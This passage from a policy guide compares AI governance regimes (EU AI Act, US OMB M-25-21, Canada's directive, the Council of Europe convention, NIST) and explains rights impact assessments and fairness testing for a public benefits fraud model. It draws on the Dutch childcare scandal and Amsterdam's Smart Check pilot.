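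Huq's argument does not bind any court, but English judges have already required something similar under equality law. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached their statutory equality duty because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether their facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse them. An agency that records what it asked its supplier and what it learned will be much better able to defend itself under either rule.

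### The United States: high-impact AI

American federal agencies work under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which OMB issued on 3 April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept much of its content. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which led first to the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

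M-25-21 applies its extra duties only to high-impact AI. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, this includes AI used in decisions about civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, employment and other programmes. Rent support clearly falls within this class. To avoid the duties, an agency could argue that officers, not the score, provide the required "principal basis" for a suspension. That argument is weaker for the decision to open an investigation, because the score may be the only reason for it.

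For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and assess its impact,
- monitor it for harmful effects,
- train the staff who operate it,
- provide a failsafe, meaning a mechanism that limits the harm if the system goes wrong,
- offer an appeal process and a way for users to give feedback.

If an agency cannot adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the system. It may waive a practice for a particular system if compliance would seriously obstruct a critical operation, but it must report the waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly. The memorandum binds only federal agencies and creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue simply because an agency skipped the testing. A state or city benefits office would need to check its own state or local law.

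Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch off the systems. Shortly afterwards, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on an inquiry to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed the monitoring rules and independent review were incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated lists.

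Some agencies reduced their duties by reclassifying AI systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Either change may be correct, since an office assistant doesn't necessarily make decisions about people. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document-search tool that the Department of Energy had not classed as high-impact.

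According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the US Office of Personnel Management advised in August that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact. Yet an applicant with a low rating may never reach the person who makes the hiring decision. The EU, by contrast, lists AI for evaluating job candidates among the high-risk uses in Annex III of its AI Act. An American agency that follows the personnel office's reasoning should at least record what share of applicants or claimants a person examines without the AI's help.

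### Canada: impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. This avoids much of the argument over who really decided. A department answers a long questionnaire about the system and publishes the result, which places it on one of four levels:

| Level | Expected effect on people | Final decision |
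|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may decide |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must decide |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person must decide |

Higher levels also bring more demanding peer review, fuller explanations and more senior approval. Each level covers a quarter of the questionnaire's maximum impact score. Departments earn a 15 per cent reduction in their impact score if their safeguards score at least 80 per cent of the available points. Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but this reduction would move a system with a raw score of 55 per cent from Level III to Level II, removing one of the most important safeguards, the requirement that a person make the final decision.

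The benefits agency would probably reach Level III, because an eviction is hard to reverse. Its managers should check which level the raw score alone would give, and keep a human decision-maker if that level is III or IV.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up a Framework Convention on AI, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them. Governments that join must protect dignity, equality, privacy and transparency throughout an AI system's life, hold someone responsible for harm, and identify and reduce risks to human rights and democracy. People whose rights a system significantly affects must get enough information to challenge the decision or the system's use, and be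 able to complain to a competent authority.

Governments have more freedom in how they treat other private companies. They may apply the convention's principles directly to these companies, as Norway has declared it will, or take other suitable measures. The EU plans to apply the principles to companies through the AI Act.

The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, but the treaty is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, but only the EU had ratified. Once those conditions are met, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. As of 23 October, the earliest possible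 date was therefore 1 February 2027.

For the benefits agency, the convention is only a guide to future law. The older European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state of the Council of Europe, and a claimant can rely on it today.

### National-security exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a National Security System. The Framework Convention lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, though they must still respect international human-rights law.

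Governments give two main reasons for exempting national security agencies from AI rules. Publishing how a surveillance system works can help the people it is meant to find avoid it, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Exempt agencies may have their own rules. Vought's memorandum cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles. However, policy is moving towards faster adoption. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a presidential directive of June 2026 that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of advanced models and data centres.

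The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and other civil-society groups objected to a blanket exemption for national security while the EU was negotiating the Act. Such an exemption removes safeguards where mistakes can be gravest and where people are least able to defend themselves, since someone on a secret watchlist may never learn that a system put them there. It also gives governments a reason to stretch the meaning of national security to include protest or migration. The need for secrecy justifies keeping an assessment from the public, but not skipping it, because a judge or inspector with security clearance could still read it.

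The word "exclusively" limits the EU exemption. If the benefits agency lets the security service use its fraud model, the agency's own use stays under the Act. Managers should be suspicious of a supplier who calls a product security technology and suggests that the ordinary rules no longer apply.

### NIST's voluntary framework

Many organisations use NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) to give project teams a working routine, which none of these laws provides. The framework is voluntary and open to any organisation. It has four functions. Governing means assigning responsibility and setting rules for the whole organisation. Mapping means establishing what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measuring means testing and tracking those risks, and managing means deciding which to reduce, accept or avoid, and then acting.

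At the benefits agency, governing would include naming the official who can switch off the score. Mapping would identify tenants with irregular earnings as a group at risk, and measuring would show how often the model wrongly flags them. Managing might mean excluding them from scoring until the error rate falls. Teams repeat these steps as conditions change.

Following the framework does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The EU has its own harmonised standards for that purpose, and a provider that meets one is legally presumed to satisfy the duties it covers. These standards were late, which was one reason for the Digital Omnibus.

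NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on 9 December 2026 and is seeking public comments. Its diagram keeps the same four functions. In July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Version 1.0 treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthy AI. Anyone who adopts the new version should compare its treatment of bias with the old one, because discrimination law applies regardless of what a voluntary framework leaves out.

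### Classifying the benefits agency

On the terms that the agency's managers have set, the likely classification is:

| Regime | Class of the fraud score | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, as a public-benefits system | Meet deployer duties from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 if the extra time for existing systems applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside, unless officers draw strongly on the score | Keep the officers' review meaningful, or obtain a law that authorises automated decisions |
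| UK law | Outside Article 22C if officers are meaningfully involved | Inquire into the score's reliability, as Huq's reading of *Tameside* requires |
| US M-25-21 | High-impact, if the agency is federal | Complete the minimum practices before use |
| Canada's directive | Probably Level III, if the agency is federal | Publish the assessment and have a person decide |
| Framework Convention | Within its scope | Nothing yet, as the treaty is not in force |
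| NIST framework | No classes | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires its use |

The GDPR and UK entries depend on what officers do each day, so a manager who proposes to cut the fraud team should first have to ask the lawyers for a new classification.

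## Assessing the effect on human rights

Besides its legal duties, the benefits agency needs to know which tenants the fraud score could hurt, and how badly. It has to study these questions in a documented impact assessment before it uses the system. Many organisations leave the assessment until they have signed the contract, when they can only choose how to describe the risks. A childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands showed why the assessment has to cover more than the software.

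### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after news reports that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to collect benefits and leave, politicians demanded a crackdown on fraud. The same year, the office began using a model that learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. Staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the model had selected an application.

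One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parent without it could therefore get a higher score than a Dutch parent with the same income and childcare bill. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners living lawfully in the country could receive the allowance, and the office could check their residence status without treating nationality as a sign of fraud. The authority also found that the office had kept data on the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people and had used nationality to search for organised fraud.

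The steps that followed selection did the most damage. If parents could not document a small part of their childcare costs, the office reclaimed the whole allowance. For example, a family that had received €10,000 in a year but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own contribution would have had to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Parents whom the office accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a normal repayment plan. Some lost their homes or jobs, and marriages broke down. Child-protection authorities placed more than 1,600 children from affected families in care. However, Statistics Netherlands found that similar families had faced such measures about as often, so it is unclear how many of these removals the scandal caused.

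Some families were harmed by decisions that did not involve the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency of fraud. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 of these families, but most of them waited years longer for redress.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The Data Protection Authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a fraud blacklist of about 270,000 people. The fines probably mattered less than the publicity, because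 one part of the state was paying another. In May 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the Tax Administration.

The government had promised €30,000 to each wronged parent. It later added debt relief, payments to the children and compensation for further losses. About 69,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. The government planned to finish in 2027, so the work was still going on in 2026, more than five years after the promise.

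### Carrying out an assessment

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) for public bodies. It divides an assessment into five phases: planning, assessing and reducing harm, deciding and reporting, monitoring, and consultation, which runs through all the others.

The assessors first describe the whole process, from the claim form to the rent payment and any later recovery of money. Describing only the risk score would have left out the Dutch rule on full repayment. The assessors also record how often and for how long the agency will run the system.

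Next they list the people it could affect. For the benefits agency, these include claimants, their children and other people registered at the same address. It is better to ask whose lives produce unusual data than to use broad labels such as "vulnerable people", which are of little use here. The answers include seasonal workers, separated parents who share custody, and tenants whose names different offices have spelled differently.

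Consultation should begin before the list is final. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* suggests that, in fraud detection, migrant organisations can point out language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing that the project team would miss. Guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights also treats affected people's views as essential to judging how severe a harm is. For example, an official may regard a six-week delay as an inconvenience, but a tenant knows how the landlord will respond after four weeks. The agency should pay people for their time, show them the draft letters as well as the plans, and record what it changed as a result.

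The assessors then name each right at stake. Project teams tend to consider only privacy and discrimination. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), is based on 38 interviews with developers, users and experts in five countries. None of the interviewees on law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and none of those on education mentioned the right to education. The simplest remedy is to go through the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights article by article and give a reason for leaving any right out.

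*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for rating the risks. It is designed for researchers who apply for EU funding and is not official EU guidance, but it suits public bodies too. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to repair (Rijo, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026).

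The method produces no overall score because an average can hide a serious risk. If a system posed a very high risk to housing through evictions, but a low risk to data protection and two other rights, numbering the levels from one to four would give an average of 1.75, which is below medium. Assessors should also measure the share of people affected within each group, because a scoring error that affected all forty deaf claimants would affect only a tiny share of 100,000 claims.

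A serious risk may still be justified if it passes a proportionality test. The Council of Europe's draft *Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the elements of this test as lawfulness, a legitimate aim, necessity, proportionality and a fair balance. The agency has to show that the law permits the interference, that it serves a proper purpose, that nothing less intrusive would work about as well, and that the benefit outweighs the harm.

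In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague applied this kind of test to SyRI, a system that linked government records to find possible welfare fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But it held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so nobody could check whether the intrusion was justified.

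The agency should test each input in this way, because a system that is justified overall can still contain an unjustified input. Comparing declared earnings with tax records is closely tied to the legal question. Counting anonymous tip-offs is not necessary, since an officer can read and judge each one without their number raising the score. Removing that count would also prevent a landlord who wants to empty a building from raising tenants' scores with false reports.

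Removing an input is generally a better measure than training staff to be careful with it. FRA's interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but oversight did not prevent the harm in the Dutch case, where officials examined high-scoring applications by hand. Each measure needs a named person responsible for it, a deadline and a way of checking whether it worked. The assessors then rate the risks again, counting only the measures that the agency has funded.

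A senior official who does not depend on the project's success should decide whether to proceed, narrow the use, wait or refuse. The official should also set a review date. The review should happen earlier if there is, for example, a new data source, a change in benefits law, a cut in the number of fraud officers or a rise in successful appeals.

### A page from the benefits agency's assessment

The table below covers the rights to social security and equal treatment for tenants with irregular earnings and tenants whose names differ between official records. The likelihood ratings are provisional because nobody has tested the model yet.

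| Group and right | How the harm could happen | Severity | Likelihood | Measure and person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings: social security | An officer mistakes a seasonal peak for undeclared income and suspends rent support | Very high, as an eviction is hard to reverse | High | Compare income over the period the law uses, and keep paying until the tenant has had 28 days to answer the evidence (head of the fraud team) |
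| Irregular earnings: equal treatment | Disabled people and carers who work in short spells face more investigations than people with steady jobs | High | High | Remove "number of employers" from the model and compare how often it flags each group (data manager) |
| Differing names: social security | The system attaches another person's earnings to the claim, and the officer stops the payment | Very high | Medium | Confirm identity from a second record before scoring (records manager) |
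| Differing names: equal treatment | Failed matches raise the score, so migrants face more investigations | High | High | Send failed matches to the records team, not to fraud officers (records manager) |

A tenants' group suggested the 28 days. The agency had proposed ten, but seasonal workers told the group that former employers often take three weeks to send a payslip. The agency also considered not scoring people with irregular earnings at all. It kept that option in case the tests show that the model cannot distinguish their honest claims from false ones.

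The senior official permits tests on old claims but no live use. The assessors must rate all four risks again after the tests. If either risk to social security is still high, the agency will not score that group. If neither is, the permission lasts twelve months, and the official can renew it.

### Four instruments compared

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which becomes compulsory in December 2027, has six items under *Article 27*:

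- (a) the process in which the agency will use the system,
- (b) the period and frequency of use,
- (c) the people and groups likely to be affected,
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them,
- (e) the human oversight,
- (f) what the agency will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

An agency could complete all six items truthfully without considering whether it needs the system. The list includes no proportionality test or comparison with alternatives, and item (f) is more about responding to harm than preventing it. The Act does not require consultation either. Recital 96, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces, only says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. In similar cases, a deployer may also rely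 on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The agency should be wary of doing so, because the provider does not know the tenants. A public body may assess more than Article 27 requires or decide not to use the system.

The official template is still a draft. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026), the European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and announces trials with deployers. Deployers will have to use the template once the Commission has adopted the final version. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for public consultation on the template, and outsiders can now use the consultation to request the missing questions on alternatives.

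The GDPR requires an older assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The DPIA covers necessity and proportionality, which Article 27 of the AI Act leaves out, and in principle it extends to every right. In practice, according to Mantelero, assessors give limited attention to rights other than data protection, and translating other harms into data-protection categories obscures the reasons for their decisions. For example, a Dutch official could have assessed in detail how long to store nationality data without considering how reclaiming an allowance would affect a family.

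HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, starts with an analysis of the context to identify the systems that need a closer look. Consultation, a detailed assessment and a plan for reducing harm follow. *HUDERIA* rates impacts by scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood, and includes effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on individuals. The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first practical tools a year later, according to the Council's *HUDERIA Méthodologie et modèle*. The method is voluntary, even for countries that join the Framework Convention.

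Canada's scored questionnaire is quicker than the other methods and makes systems easy to compare. However, because it adds the scores into a total, a good answer on one subject can offset a bad one on another, a problem that Mantelero's method avoids.

| Instrument | Who must use it | Proportionality test | Consultation of affected people | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act assessment | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems | No | Encouraged | The market surveillance authority receives the completed template, and public bodies publish a summary |
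| DPIA | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Yes | Where appropriate | The data-protection authority, if a high risk remains or it asks; no duty to publish |
| HUDERIA | Nobody | Part of a wider human-rights analysis | Central to the method | Whoever the user chooses |
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments, for systems under the directive | Not as a separate test | Covered by questions | The public |

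An agency in the EU would do best to write one document that satisfies both laws. The amended Article 27 permits cross-references to the DPIA, and the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, combines the two assessments. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program from Catalonia's data-protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. The agency could borrow HUDERIA's approach to consultation, which both laws treat as optional.

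### Whether assessments change decisions

Nobody can say how well Article 27 works, because the duty it imposes has not yet taken effect. Earlier evidence is discouraging. None of the developers and users whom FRA interviewed in 2024 and early 2025 assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. The sample was small, and many interviewees were still waiting for guidance, but they worked in sensitive areas such as asylum, policing and public benefits. In 2024, nearly four years after the childcare scandal brought down the Dutch government, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems it was using.

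Requiring more assessments may only produce more paperwork. The organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment, and it has often already spent money on the system. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes the Article 27 assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the template. One of FRA's interviewees argued that a system was not high-risk because the organisation's safeguards had ruled out every risk, which assumes what an assessment should test. Better forms will not solve this problem, although they help people who are willing but inexperienced, and some interviewees asked for them.

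Such reasoning is riskier for the author when the assessment is published. A tenants' group can then compare the agency's assumptions with what happens to its members, and cite any discrepancy in a complaint or court case. But a summary may reveal little, and ECNL points out that assessments of police, migration and border systems will go into a closed part of the EU database. Banks and insurers do not have to publish theirs at all. Journalists and campaigners can sometimes get a public body's full assessment through a freedom-of-information request.

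Outside review goes further than self-assessment if the reviewers have time and expertise. FRA considers self-assessment effective only alongside independent oversight with adequate resources. Article 27 offers less than that, because the agency must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but does not have to wait for approval. Equality bodies and similar institutions can demand documents under the Act, but many will first hear of a system when somebody complains about it.

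The power to refuse matters most, and Amsterdam's experience shows how hard it is to use. The city spent years developing Smart Check, a model for finding welfare applications that deserved investigation, and took unusual care to make it fair. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that a council representing benefit recipients and their advocates objected to the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. The model was biased in new ways and no better than caseworkers at finding problems, and the city abandoned it.

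Supporters can reasonably say that the process worked, because the city never put the model into regular use. The recipients' council could say that it had given the right answer before the pilot, at much lower cost. The project continued despite the council's objection until measured results stopped it. The benefits agency should therefore state the stopping conditions as figures in its written decision before it sees any test results, and let the tenants' groups add to the assessment a page that the project manager cannot edit. If the senior official overrules what the groups write there, the agency should publish the reasons next to their page.

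## Testing accuracy and fairness

The benefits agency has permission to run the fraud model on old claims. Before using the model on live claims, the agency needs to find out how often it is wrong and which claimants its mistakes affect. The agency can learn very little about either from a single accuracy figure, which a supplier may well advertise.

### Counting the errors

A test compares the model's flags with what careful officers concluded about the same claims. A flagged claim is either fraudulent (a true positive) or honest (a false positive). An unflagged claim is either fraudulent (a false negative) or honest (a true negative). A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix.

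Suppose that 1 per cent of the agency's 100,000 yearly claims are fraudulent. This share is the base rate. The model catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is 4,950 out of 99,000 honest claims, or 5 per cent. The false negative rate is 100 out of 1,000 fraudulent claims, or 10 per cent. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 5,850, or 15.4 per cent, so most of the claimants the model flags are honest.

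Precision is this low because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of honest claimants affects many people. The model is still useful for choosing which files to check. If officers picked 5,850 claims at random, they would find about 59 frauds instead of 900.

The model classifies 94,950 claims correctly, an overall accuracy of 95 per cent. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate, so overall accuracy is not a useful measure when fraud is rare.

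Precision also depends on the base rate in the test data. A supplier may test its model on past investigations, where fraud is far more common than among ordinary claims. If half the test claims were fraudulent, the same model would have a precision of 94.7 per cent. The supplier could report that figure honestly, even though 11 out of 13 flags would still be wrong when the agency used the model on ordinary claims.

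Missed fraud is harder to count, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged claims would contain only about one fraud. If the model caught nine of ten known frauds in a test, its true detection rate would probably lie between about 60 and 98 per cent. The agency needs several hundred confirmed frauds to estimate this rate, and a random sample of all claims to estimate the base rate. Confirmed frauds from old cases also include only the kinds that officers knew how to find.

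### Moving the threshold

All these figures belong to one threshold. An invented example shows what moving it could do:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 9,900 | 8.8% |
| Current | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 990 | 41.4% |
| Very high | 400 | 600 | 198 | 66.9% |

Raising the threshold from its current level to high would spare 3,960 honest households an investigation and miss 200 more frauds, or about 20 households spared per missed fraud. Raising it again, from high to very high, would spare fewer than three households for each additional fraud missed. The agency can weigh these trade-offs using its earlier estimates of the harm each error does. If a missed fraud does less harm than 20 needless investigations, the current threshold is too low.

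### Comparing groups

The overall rates can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the claims come from tenants with irregular earnings, and fraud is no more common among them. If the model wrongly flags 12 per cent of their honest claims and 3.25 per cent of everyone else's, the overall false positive rate is still 5 per cent. The agency therefore needs a confusion matrix for each group in its impact assessment.

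There are several ways to compare these matrices. The table includes the four criteria that Chouldechova (2017) defines in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and one that the city of Amsterdam chose for its welfare model.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of all claimants whom the model flags |
| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of flags that are correct |
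| Calibration | The share of fraudulent claims at each score |
| Error rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group |

A model generally cannot satisfy predictive parity and error rate balance together when base rates differ. To see why, take a group of N people with base rate p. Write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The model correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) honest people in the group gives Chouldechova's identity:

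FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, two groups of 1,000 people would look like this:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent people | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
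| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17.1% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an honest person in the group with more fraud is more than twice as likely to be flagged. The agency could lower the second group's threshold until its false positive rate also reached 40 per cent. The model would then wrongly flag 280 people in that group, and if it caught no more fraud, precision there would fall to 39 per cent. In practice it would catch some more fraud, so the false negative rates would no longer match.

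The conflict also arises at low base rates. If fraud were twice as common in one group, at 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, keeping precision and detection equal would roughly double that group's false positive rate, from 5 to 10.1 per cent. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no false positive errors. The identity can therefore help to find faults. In the example above, tenants with irregular earnings have the same base rate as everyone else, so the gap between 12 and 3.25 per cent is not mathematically unavoidable, and the agency should look for a bad input.

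The best-known dispute over these measures concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both were right about the figures, but ProPublica used error rates and Northpointe used predictive parity. In the data on 6,150 Florida defendants that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both measures.

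Mathematics cannot settle which measure to use, so the choice should depend on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties. The agency's flags lead to investigations, so it should give most weight to the false positive rate. If a flag instead led to an offer of debt advice, the false negative rate would matter more, because the people harmed would be those the model missed.

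### When the base rate is itself biased

The identity assumes each group's base rate is known, but an agency only knows about the fraud it has found. If two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 100 frauds, and officers investigate 30 per cent of one group at random and 10 per cent of the other, they will find about 30 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. A model that treats every claim without a recorded fraud as honest will rate the first group as three times as risky. A fairness test on the same records will appear to confirm this, and someone may then cite the identity to argue that the unequal false positive rates are unavoidable.

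In a better test, officers investigate a random sample of claims from every group with the same thoroughness. They should not see the model's scores or, where possible, claimants' names or nationalities. This takes staff time and subjects some honest people to a check, so the sample should be no larger than the test requires. Random sampling cannot correct an unfair definition of fraud. If officers record a seasonal worker's muddled form as fraud but a salaried worker's as a mistake, the new labels will include that difference too.

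### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few public systems have had a thorough outside test. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence about such systems in use. Amsterdam's Smart Check, the welfare model that the city abandoned, is an exception. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists wrote their own tests and city officials ran them on the real records, returning only totals to protect applicants' privacy.

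Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019 to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications go to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them justified. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and staff made the final decision.

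The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the verdict depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
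| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. But their false positive rate, which counts only people who should not have been flagged, was 70 per cent higher. The two measures would be nearly the same if only 1 per cent of applicants were worth investigating. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating, which is why the measures differ here.

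The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they erred more often against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, data scientists reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave those from people with a Western nationality more weight and those from people with a non-Western nationality less. They did the reverse among the other applications. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and suspicion, and the false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in the share of wrong flags grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Before the pilot, the city stated in its Algorithm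 Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it chose applications better than staff did.

The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

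Part of the failure was a base-rate problem. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the population on benefits. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for real applications and that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 per cent difference would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women, a gap that chance could produce. A pilot of this size could show that the model wasn't ready, but not exactly whom it disadvantaged.

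Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose bias the city had just measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials. Their argument is a good reason to audit and retrain caseworkers, but it doesn't justify using a model that performs no better.

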